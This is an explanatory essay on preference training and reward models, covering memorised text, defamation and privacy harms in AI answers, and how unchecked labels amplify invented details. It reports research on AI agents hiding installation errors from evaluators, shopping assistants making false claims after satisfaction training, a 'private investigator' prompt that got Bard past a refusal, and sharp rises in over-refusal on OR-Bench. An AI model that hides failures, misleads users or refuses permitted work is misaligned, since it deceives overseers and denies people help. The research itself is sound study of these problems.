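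The experiment with random passages gives some idea of what would happen if a reward model remembered none of the passages, because every pair would then resemble a random one. The random pairs had the same form, but the policy had not necessarily memorised the originals. Copying from books fell only to 12.6% with these pairs, compared with 1.6% with memorised passages. Chen, Brahman and colleagues suggest that it is hard for the policy to prefer one version unless it has memorised the other.

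Random passages still produced about three-quarters of the improvement on web text, so part of ParaPO's effect may come from a general shift away from the wording of web pages. A reward model could learn this shift too. A language model wrote all the paraphrases and people probably wrote most of the originals, so the reward model could predict the labels well by giving higher scores to the language model's style. It might then give the harbour sentence a low score for sounding like a novelist, whether or not anyone had written it before.

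A developer could check for this by pairing newly written human passages, which no model has memorised, with paraphrases from the same language model. If the reward model still scored the paraphrases higher, its scores would reflect style.

A reward model built from the same pretrained model as the policy has a better chance of detecting copied text, because it starts with the same memorised passages. It might learn to give familiar wording a lower score, even for memorised passages outside the training pairs. But it would also penalise scripture, standard legal notices and other text that anyone may repeat. Further training could weaken its memory of the passages. It would also be less useful for a policy with different training data, which is presumably why the researchers selected a new set of memorised passages for each model they trained.

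## Defamation and private information

Two sentences in the answer about Norbert Pellgrave could harm him. One falsely states that he was convicted of fraud, which may defame him, and the other gives his correct home address, which may breach his privacy. Reporting the conviction would usually be legitimate if it were real, whereas the address exposes him only because it is correct.

### The parts of defamation

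Defamation is roughly a false statement that damages someone's reputation, though the exact definition varies between countries. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that American law also requires the speaker to have communicated the statement to someone other than its subject, and to have been at fault. A scorer therefore has five parts to consider.

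| Part | What the prompt and answer show | What needs outside facts |
|---|---|---|
| It identifies a person | The name or description | Whether that fits one real person |
| It would damage the person's reputation | The accusation | Who reads it, and what they already think of the person |
| It is presented as fact | The user's request and the wording of the answer | What the reader knows about the system's reliability |
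| It is false | Usually very little | Court files, news reports and other records |
| The speaker published it and was at fault | Usually nothing | Who received it, what the company knew and what care it took |

Many people are called Brian Lee, so a name alone may not identify anyone. A description can identify someone without naming him, as "the man who opened Wexcombe Pier" identifies Pellgrave. Damage is usually obvious from the words, as with a claim that someone was convicted of fraud, but it sometimes depends on facts about the person. The claim that Pellgrave ordered a steak would embarrass him only if he ran a vegan charity.

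The prompt often determines whether an accusation counts as a statement of fact. Henderson and colleagues imagine a model that accuses Brian Lee of robbery. The accusation is a statement of fact if the user asked for information about Lee, and probably also if they asked what crimes he had committed. If the user asked for a story about a robber named Brian Lee, it is fiction, and a user who later presents it as true may be liable instead. A request for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night is ambiguous, because the user may want a story or may already believe the accusation.

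Falsity is much harder to detect from the text. Henderson and colleagues point out that invented accusations come with the same kinds of details as real ones, including quotations and newspaper articles that do not exist. GPT-3.5 wrote that Lemley, one of the three researchers, had been liable for misappropriating trade secrets. This was false, but he had written academic articles about trade secrets, which may explain the error. A reward model that had also learned to associate him with trade secrets might rate the accusation as plausible.

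Records can also fail to show whether an accusation is true. English law generally requires the defendant to prove that a damaging statement is true, while in American cases on matters of public concern the claimant has to prove that it is false. A developer faces a similar choice when a search finds nothing: count the accusation as false or let it pass.

The required degree of fault depends on the person defamed. An American public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person generally needs to prove only that the speaker should have known it was false. During training, no member of the public has read the answer, so no one has grounds to sue yet. A developer can therefore ignore fault and penalise any false, damaging statement of fact about an identifiable person, which is stricter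 than the law. Of the remaining elements, falsity most often requires records to check.

### Which facts decided the court cases

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 even though ChatGPT's accusation was false. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. It replied with an invented claim that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzling the foundation's money. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's three separate reasons for rejecting the claim:

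1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen its warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information.
2. Walters did not prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he left unchallenged an expert's testimony that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors. The court also treated him as a public figure, so he needed to prove actual malice.
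3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the claims were untrue and never published them. An expert for OpenAI testified that the output contained warnings, contradictions and other red flags. A text-only scorer could detect those, but not Riehl's experience with ChatGPT or what he did afterwards. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects harder cases when readers rely on a false statement or repeat it widely.

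The same facts might also defeat a claim in England and Wales, where the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation. Tedone notes that a claimant would struggle to show this if only one person had read the statement and that person did not believe it. The size of a chatbot statement's audience is hard to establish because users may receive different answers to similar prompts. English courts have not yet settled who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement.

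Henderson and colleagues had predicted that a general disclaimer would rarely protect a company, because many users ignore them. The Georgia court gave the warnings considerable weight, but the reader in that case understood them. A reward model that gave higher scores to responses with disclaimers might lead the policy to attach one to every accusation without making the accusations more accurate.

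Walters also argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent. The court disagreed, because that rule would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it had been. Henderson and colleagues distinguish knowing that a model makes mistakes from knowing about a particular falsehood. A company that knows its model keeps repeating a specific false claim and does nothing is in a weaker legal position.

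Notice of that kind may matter in *Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports James Keene's allegation that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, described him as serving a life sentence and attributed this to Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article said no such thing. He also alleges that false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. A judge let part of the case proceed that month, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. His allegations remain unproven. A scorer given the Wikipedia article could check the attribution, but it would need Google's correspondence to check whether Keene had warned the company.

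A Delaware court allowed another case to proceed on July 24, 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and made no finding about whether Google was at fault. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge would not dismiss that theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discusses the theory as a possible way to prove actual malice. The chatbot's statement is weak evidence on its own, because a chatbot may also give false information about its own programming.

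A Munich court found that Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). The court held Google legally liable (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). Google was contesting the ruling in June 2026.

Checking answers during training could affect a company's legal position. Henderson and colleagues warn that corrections may help a claimant prove that the company knew its model made a particular kind of false statement. But this work may also count as reasonable care, and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped its defense against Walters. A developer that records the false accusations its checker finds therefore has good reason to act on them.

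### Rewarding only positive statements

Henderson and colleagues describe how a company could reduce its risk without checking any records, by training its model to say only positive things about people. Recognising whether a sentence is positive or negative is much easier than finding out whether it is true. In 2023, several models scored above 97% on a popular test of sentiment. This shortcut would prevent many false accusations, but it would also hide true ones, including those about harm that historical figures did.

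A text-only penalty for defamation tends to have the same result. In the earlier example, 30% of the conviction claims were false, and the scorer did best by flagging every claim when a false accusation counted as ten times as bad as a lost true report. At that ratio, flagging is better whenever the chance of falsehood is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the policy would learn to leave out even accusations that are probably true.

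The KL penalty weakens this effect without making it more selective. Suppose a policy answers questions about 2,000 obscure people, with a 50% chance of mentioning a conviction for each. It makes about 1,000 accusations, of which 300 are false. If the reward model scores every accusation 3β below an answer that mentions no conviction, the best policy divides the odds of each accusation by e³, or about 20. About 95 accusations remain, and 30% of them are still false.

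If the same penalty applied only to accusations that the earlier court-record check flagged, about 668 true accusations (about 95% of the true ones) and 56 false ones would remain. Fewer than 8% of the remaining accusations would be false.

A text-only reward model can still avoid penalizing an accurate account of Richard Nixon's part in the Watergate cover-up, because its training data covered those events. The true reports it wrongly penalizes are mostly about less famous people, such as a town councillor convicted of taking bribes.

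Training a model to refuse such questions can also fail when the wording changes. In 2023, Peter Henderson and two colleagues found that Bard would not answer a simple question about what Henderson was accused of. When they began the prompt with "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct.

### Invented lawsuits and the Apertus 1.5 test

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from a Swiss project led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests the developers ran before the October 2026 release to see whether the models would defame private people. In one, they used a two-stage prompt to try to make a model invent details of a lawsuit that did not exist. In the other, they looked for answers that gave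 enough correct information to identify a private person but also made false claims about that person's life.

The testers prompted the model in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script. Results varied widely between languages and names, but the model refused to answer in the vast majority of cases. When it did answer, it added a disclaimer or gave too little information for a reader to connect the claims with a real person. It almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. The developers judged the model better than other widely used open models and did not block its release.

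Xu, Turki and colleagues report these results in words, without counts, so the failure rate is unclear. Every lawsuit in the lawsuit test is invented, so a model that denied all lawsuits would pass. To rule this out, a tester could include people with real lawsuits and check whether the model acknowledged those lawsuits when it had access to the court records.

Other results in the report make this a reasonable concern. OR-Bench measures how often a model refuses benign requests. After learning from example answers, the smaller model refused 3.6% of the benchmark's hardest questions, and by the end of training it refused 81.5%. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of those questions deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the final rate. Xu, Turki and colleagues do not connect this increase with the defamation tests, but a model that refuses so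 often may do well on those tests without distinguishing true accusations from false ones.

Apertus 1.5 declines questions about invented things much more often than the previous version did, but it is no better at short factual questions about real ones. The smaller model declined 87.1% of questions about fabricated entities, up from 27.0%. It answered 71.5% of questions about real subjects incorrectly, almost the same as before. Rejecting an invented lawsuit may therefore be easier for the model than describing a real one accurately.

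### The same address in three settings

Privacy depends more on who shares information with whom than on whether the information is accurate. Under contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whether sharing information violates privacy depends on five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms of sharing. Those terms, called transmission principles, might require consent or restrict what the recipient may do with the information.

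Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, express the test formally. A flow F fits its context if:

for every (s, s_d, r, i) in F, there is a p in P such that p(s, s_d, r, i) = true

Here s is the subject, s_d the sender, r the recipient, i the type of information, and P the set of transmission principles for that context. Every piece of information in the flow needs at least one principle that allows it. The formula has no term for whether the information is true.

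Suppose someone asks three AI systems, "Where does Norbert Pellgrave live?", and each replies, "14 Tanner's Row, Wexcombe." All three replies give the same type of information about the same person.

| Sender | Recipient | Terms of sharing | Is the flow proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parcel company's assistant | The driver with a parcel he ordered | For this delivery only | Yes |
| An ambulance service's assistant | The dispatcher handling his emergency call | For this emergency only | Yes |
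| A public chatbot | A stranger | He has not agreed to any sharing | No |

The prompt and answer are the same in all three settings, but the verdict changes, so the harm is fact-dependent by the swap test. If the driver asked again a week later out of curiosity, the sender and recipient would be the same as for the delivery, but the request would break the terms.

A developer can supply some of these facts. The parcel company knows which system is answering and could give the scorer the driver's identity and the list of today's deliveries. The scorer could then judge the answer correctly from its input. A claim in the prompt is weaker evidence, because a stranger can also type "I'm delivering his parcel." A public chatbot often can't check such a claim, so its developer might choose to have it withhold private addresses from everyone.

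### Training with contextual-integrity rewards

Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to judge whether information flows comply with the law. They used 6,348 cases involving the GDPR (the EU's privacy law), HIPAA (the American health privacy law) and the EU AI Act. The model classified the conduct in each case as permitted, prohibited or not covered by the relevant law.

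They first trained the model to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, using only responses that passed a check for relevance and legal compliance. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the known result for the case and 0 otherwise. The table gives its accuracy on the test cases.

| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
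| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the original model | 88.05% | 76.74% | 47.16% | 70.65% |
| OpenThinker-7B, the same model trained on general reasoning | 87.26% | 81.39% | 70.50% | 79.71% |
| After imitating legal reasoning | 91.71% | 86.04% | 84.33% | 87.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.19% | 88.37% | 84.33% | 88.29% |

The average rose by 17.64 percentage points, with most of the improvement coming from imitating worked examples, including the earlier training on general reasoning. Reinforcement learning contributed only 0.93 points. Since the test set held about a fifth of the cases, that is roughly three more correct GDPR verdicts and one more correct HIPAA verdict.

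Reinforcement learning helped more when the model had to identify the parts of a case. It raised average accuracy from 71.75% to 75.33% on multiple-choice questions about details such as who had sent the information. The original model had scored 72.17%, so imitation alone had not improved accuracy on this task.

Hu and colleagues gave the model a description of each case and used a known verdict for the reward. This tests whether a model can reason from the relevant facts it is given, but not whether it can discover that a user is a stranger or whether it would withhold an address when writing its own answer.

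Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, trained models to make such disclosures themselves. In Lan's setup, an AI agent has background information about a user and must complete a task while sharing only what the task requires. A model booking a restaurant, for example, might need to mention an allergy but not a salary. Lan generated 729 artificial examples, each with a list of details the agent may share and a list of details it must withhold.

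Reinforcement learning on these examples reduced inappropriate disclosures across several model families and sizes, while task performance stayed about the same or improved. The trained models also leaked less private information on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with human annotations. Prompting a model to reason about contextual integrity reduced leaks even without this training. But models designed for general reasoning did worse overall than ordinary language models in Lan's comparison, so more reasoning does not necessarily improve judgements about privacy.

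The two lists are as important to Lan's method as the training algorithm. They specify in advance which disclosures are proper, so no one has to investigate a real person's circumstances to compute the training signal. To use the same approach for Pellgrave, a developer would need to know who was asking for his address and what he had agreed to.

### When accuracy makes the harm worse

Truth is generally a defense to defamation, although some countries also require the statement to serve a public interest. A true statement can still breach someone's privacy, so a single fact-checking score cannot detect both harms, as Pellgrave's case illustrates.

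| Statement | State of the facts | Fact-checker's verdict | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court convicted him of fraud in 2011 | No court convicted him | False | Defamation |
| A court convicted him of fraud in 2011 | It did, and newspapers reported it | True | Usually none |
| He lives at 14 Tanner's Row | He does, and keeps it private | True | Breach of privacy |
| He lives at 14 Tanner's Row | He lives elsewhere | False | None to his privacy, though strangers may bother whoever lives there |

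A reward for accuracy would favour a person's correct private address over a wrong one. If the policy first wrote a wrong address, such as 41 Tanner's Row, training could push it to replace that harmless mistake with the real address. Rewarding errors instead would not help, because the policy could then start inventing criminal convictions.

The scorer should check for defamation and privacy violations separately. For defamation, it should look for damaging statements of fact about an identifiable person and compare them with suitable records. For privacy, it should look for personal details and check whether this recipient may have them under the terms that apply. It should penalize the answer if either check finds a problem, so that high marks for accuracy cannot cancel out a disclosure of private information.

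### Checking a private fact without exposing it

Verifying an address can create a new privacy problem. A scorer that looks up Pellgrave in a confidential register receives his address and may leave copies in the developer's logs. If it searches for his name and address together through an outside service, it sends both to another company. Contextual integrity applies to these flows too, since Pellgrave may have given his address to a hospital or a parcel company without agreeing to let an AI developer use it to score answers.

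The reward can also transfer the fact to the policy. Suppose the policy guesses several addresses for Pellgrave, and the scorer rewards only the one that matches the register. Training makes the correct address more likely, so a fact that was previously only in the register may end up in the policy's weights. Penalizing only the correct address could also reveal it, because someone who compared the policy's probabilities before and after training might notice which address had become unusually unlikely.

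For a home address, the developer can avoid this by penalising every specific address the policy gives for a private person, right or wrong, unless the context permits sharing it. The scorer then needs no confidential register, but it may still need to find out whether Pellgrave has published the address himself, perhaps on his shop's website. Searching a stored copy of public web pages could establish this without sending his details to anyone else.

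Some accusations can also be penalised without checking whether they are true. Suppose the policy tells a stranger that a hospital treated Pellgrave for alcoholism, and he has never discussed such treatment publicly. The claim may defame him if it is false, and it discloses private medical information if it is true. The answer is harmful either way, so the developer can penalise it without seeing his medical records.

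An accusation that a surgeon operated while drunk is harder to handle, because patients have good reason to know about it if it is true. The best evidence may be in confidential hospital files that the developer has no right to use. The scorer could check such accusations against published decisions by courts and medical regulators, and penalise any that those decisions do not support. This would protect surgeons from invented claims, but the policy would also learn to leave out true accusations that no public body had yet confirmed.

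## What preference training does with harms the scorer cannot see

A court file or an archive page can affect a reward model only if someone consults it, either while labelling the training comparisons or while scoring an answer. If nobody does, the comparisons mainly teach the reward model how convincing people find a claim.

### Labels without fact-checking

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

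| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found an error in | The researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and earned £0.60 for each pair of answers. The researchers' sample was small and they do not claim that their own labels were unbiased, but the gap between their labels and the crowdworkers' is large.

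Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may also sound more assertive. In a related test, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating far more than a factual error did. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to penalize a confident mistake less than a refusal to answer.

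The language models in that study are old, but newer studies suggest that people still take similar shortcuts. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who corrected AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) compared full answers with versions that a filter had stripped of weakly supported claims. Raters who did not know which was which found the full answers more useful. The study had only three raters, and its result on trust was inconclusive.

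Careful human checking is possible but expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked claims from language models' answers against evidence, at about $7.50 per claim. On a sample of 50 claims, two further annotators reached the same factual verdict 94% of the time. Goodfire's researchers trained their probes on labels for roughly 5 million claims. At $7.50 each, human labels would have cost about $37.5 million.

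### What fact-checked labels can teach

Labellers sometimes prefer a false answer for its style, and better labels remove this source of error. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes a method that marks each answer as factual or not and swaps the winner and loser when labellers preferred the false one. Training then stops rewarding those falsehoods.

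Paying fact-checkers $7.50 a claim to label 10,000 pairs of answers, each pair containing one true accusation and one invented one, would cost $150,000. A text-only reward model trained on the pairs may memorise facts about some of the people in them, which helps only if the policy writes about those people again. It may also learn to make better use of facts it had already stored, as the INTRA probe did.

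The reward model will also learn any feature of the text that tends to accompany fabrications, such as extra length. Mason and Anand found that these clues are weak, and the clues may stop working during training. If long answers score lower, the policy can write shorter fabrications, and length then no longer helps detect them.

The reward model cannot consult an archive, and training on the labels doesn't change that. If a new pair contains no useful clue and concerns people about whom the model has no information, it can still do no better than chance.

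Training on fact-checked labels can also make a reward model penalise true statements. If the policy often invents crowd sizes and fact-checkers reject those answers, the reward model may learn to give a lower score to any answer that states a crowd size, even when it is correct.

### How training amplifies a preference

A small bias in the labels can have a large effect on the policy. The policy that maximises the usual goal, average reward minus the KL penalty, has an exact formula, in which π_ref is the starting policy:

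π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π\*. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the policy is π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

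Direct preference optimization takes its implicit reward from this formula for r(x, y). In the ideal case, training directly on the comparisons produces the same policy as training a reward model first, so it preserves any preference for invented details.

Suppose a user asks about the opening of Wexcombe Pier. One answer says it opened in 1991. The other adds that 3,000 people attended, a number the policy made up. Labellers who do not check the number prefer the second answer 70% of the time because it seems better informed. A reward model that matches this preference scores the second answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

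If the starting policy writes the two answers equally often and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the invented detail by e^(0.85/0.2), or about 69. Its share rises from 50% to about 98.6%. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of answers with the invented detail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 54.2% |
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

When β is 1, the policy reproduces the labellers' 70–30 split. As β gets smaller, the policy comes to produce the preferred output almost every time. Even if the starting policy had invented a crowd only 5% of the time, training with a β of 0.2 would raise the share to about 78%.

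Occasional fact-checking may not be enough to reverse this. Suppose the labellers check 20% of the comparisons and always reject the invented crowd in those, but still prefer it in 70% of the rest. They then prefer it in 56% of all comparisons, and training raises its share from 50% to 77%. They would have to check about 29% of the comparisons just to stop its share from growing.

These figures describe ideal training that runs to completion. A real run may stop well before that point, and its reward model will not match the labellers exactly.

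### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem of feedback from people who observe only part of a situation. In its main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally or add an instruction that discards any error message.

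Installing only the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA too brings the total to 11. A failed attempt with a visible error scores −4, and in this version of the example, hiding the error lowers the score to −5.

If the log reports the drivers and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks these are equally likely. The log then seems worth the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. That is better than the −4 for a visible error, so hiding a failure pays. If the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the averages are:

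| What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the second option, although the first is better. More generally, if hiding an error carries a penalty of r extra points, training selects hiding whenever the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, training selects the honest option only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

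An evaluator that overestimates how often silent logs hide failures can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator assigns a 90% probability that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is now the best choice, worth 1 point, but the evaluator scores it at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging everything is worth only −2.5, and the evaluator scores it correctly because the full log shows that nothing was hidden. Training therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail.

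Lang and colleagues define these two failures using the true value of what happened, G, and the value the evaluator expects after seeing the observations, G_obs:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, on average, it looks better than a reference policy and has a higher overestimation error. Hiding the error is an example. A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but it is actually worse. The doomed attempt is an example. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

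By their main theorem, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The wider model assumes that evaluators choose between options with Bradley-Terry probabilities, based on the value they expect from each, and that there are enough comparisons to learn those probabilities exactly.

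The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The second policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the first, so this difference is larger for the second policy. The second policy must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues show that the result extends to direct preference optimization.

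The same reasoning applies to text, with the answer in place of the log and the unchecked facts in place of the hidden events. Suppose a true detail is worth 1 point, an invented one is worth −3, and leaving the detail out is worth 0. Labellers who believe 90% of such details are true will value them at 0.6 points on average. If the policy invents half of them, their true average value is −1. Adding details still looks better to them than leaving details out, and a policy that adds them shows deceptive inflation.

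The evaluators in this model do not adjust their beliefs to the policy. If they reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the policy invented details, apparent and true value would agree on average. Labellers who learn that a language model often invents crowd sizes could therefore become more suspicious of every crowd size it gives, though they still could not tell which were genuine.

Correcting for evaluators' beliefs is difficult even when the developer knows what those beliefs are. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary training failed. The corrected method found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information to rule out a policy that hides errors. Labels from people who cannot tell true details from invented ones also lack information, because they show only how much the labellers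 value the two kinds on average.

### Attributes missing from the reward

A reward may also entirely omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a set of attributes, such as the quality and diversity of the videos a website recommends. More of each attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The reward covers only some attributes, and a machine optimises it without limit.

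The first theorem states that if this process settles down, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little further and use the freed resources for an attribute that the reward covers.

According to the second theorem, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimisation eventually takes overall value below any given level, however low. This requires the possible states above any given level of value to form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. In an example with four attributes of a recommendation system, optimising any two eventually reduced overall value, although value could rise at first.

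Truth can be an omitted attribute for a text-only reward model, but several of the assumptions fit language models badly:

- **Trade-offs.** "1991" takes no more space than "1987", so an answer can become more accurate without becoming less fluent. Accuracy competes with other qualities only in some cases, such as when the honest answer is a disappointing "I don't know".
- **Complete optimisation.** Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.
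- **No floor.** An answer can't be worse than entirely false, so accuracy may not be able to fall as far as the second theorem requires.
- **Complete omission.** The reward model's stored knowledge lets it penalise some false statements, so its score still depends partly on the truth.

The theorems therefore apply best to cases where inventing something makes an answer more attractive, and they do not predict that preference training will drive accuracy to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that holding the omitted attributes fixed prevents the damage, and that regularly updating the reward can prevent it under further conditions. A KL penalty is a crude version of the first remedy because it limits every change to the policy, good or bad.

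### Factual errors before and after preference training

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested shopping assistants before and after training them for immediate customer satisfaction. Customers saw only the prices of three products and had to ask the assistant about everything else. Each customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. The table shows how often an assistant built on Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

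| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant had the correct information, so ignorance does not explain the increase. Tests of the model's internal beliefs suggest that it could still mostly tell true claims from false ones but reported the difference less faithfully. This setting gives an unusually strong incentive to mislead, because false claims please customers, who cannot check them before giving a rating. Ordinary chat training probably has a weaker effect.

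*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts confident errors on 22,267 factual questions, meaning wrong answers whose words the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95. The researchers could measure each stage of training separately because the developers of Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B, published a copy of it from every stage.

| Stage of training | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
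|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk text only | 6.5% | 63 answers (0.3%) | 4.1% |
| After imitating example answers | 13.3% | 258 answers (1.2%) | 8.0% |
| After direct preference optimization | 21.3% | 621 answers (2.8%) | 11.6% |
| After rewards from automatic checks | 24.6% | 852 answers (3.8%) | 13.5% |

Confident errors more than doubled during preference training. Confident correct answers also increased, so part of the change is a general rise in confidence. These figures do not show whether the total number of errors grew, but a larger share of confident answers were wrong, which makes the model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

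Unchecked preference labels cannot be the only reason confident errors increase. These errors also increased when the model learned by imitating examples, and again when automatic checks supplied the reward. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) likewise found more false statements in models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning or on long written reasoning, neither of which is preference training.

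In another experiment, Huang and colleagues did measure overall accuracy. They trained Mistral 7B for ten passes over the same comparisons. The first pass barely raised the number of confident errors, from 1,615 to 1,630, and the model then answered 47.6% of the questions correctly. After ten passes, accuracy had fallen to 42.9% and confident errors had risen to 2,137, down from a peak of 2,409 after the eighth pass.

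The loss helps explain why repetition matters. If many labellers compare the same two answers and split 70–30, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is 0.85, so training has a natural stopping point. If only one labeller compares them, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Huang and colleagues capped the gap, with a lower cap where the starting model was less certain. With the cap, accuracy after ten passes was still 47.6%, and the model made 1,480 confident errors. Qwen3 8B, another model they tested, showed no runaway growth even without the cap.

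An earlier and widely known experiment is less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge answers and programs under a time limit. After training, people approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the training setup. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They question whether this experiment demonstrated that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, not whether the incentive exists.

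### When an unseen harm does not grow

A strong KL penalty limits the growth of harms the reward model cannot detect, but it also limits improvement. With β at 5, the share of answers that include the invented crowd at Wexcombe Pier rises only from 50% to 54%. Suppose labellers also prefer a polite answer to an insulting one 95% of the time, and the starting policy writes both equally often. With β still at 5, 36% of the trained policy's answers would be insulting. With β at 0.2, insults would almost disappear, but nearly every answer would include the invented crowd.

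A developer can also reward the policy for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the policy has more than a 75% chance of being right. But this scheme requires a scorer that can identify wrong answers, and a text-only reward model that lacks the facts can reward only the wording of uncertainty. A bonus of 0.85 for leaving out the crowd figure would stop the invented figure from spreading, but it would discourage genuine figures just as much.

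*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when a model is trained on example answers rather than with a reward. The researchers rewrote the examples to include only claims the model could already recall consistently. The trained model became better at declining questions it could not answer, but it covered fewer facts and declined more questions it could have answered.

Some unseen harms have no effect on the score, so ideal training makes them neither more nor less common. If the policy wrongly gives the pier's opening date as 1987 in 40% of its answers and correctly gives 1991 in the rest, and the reward model scores both versions equally, ideal training leaves the error rate at 40%.

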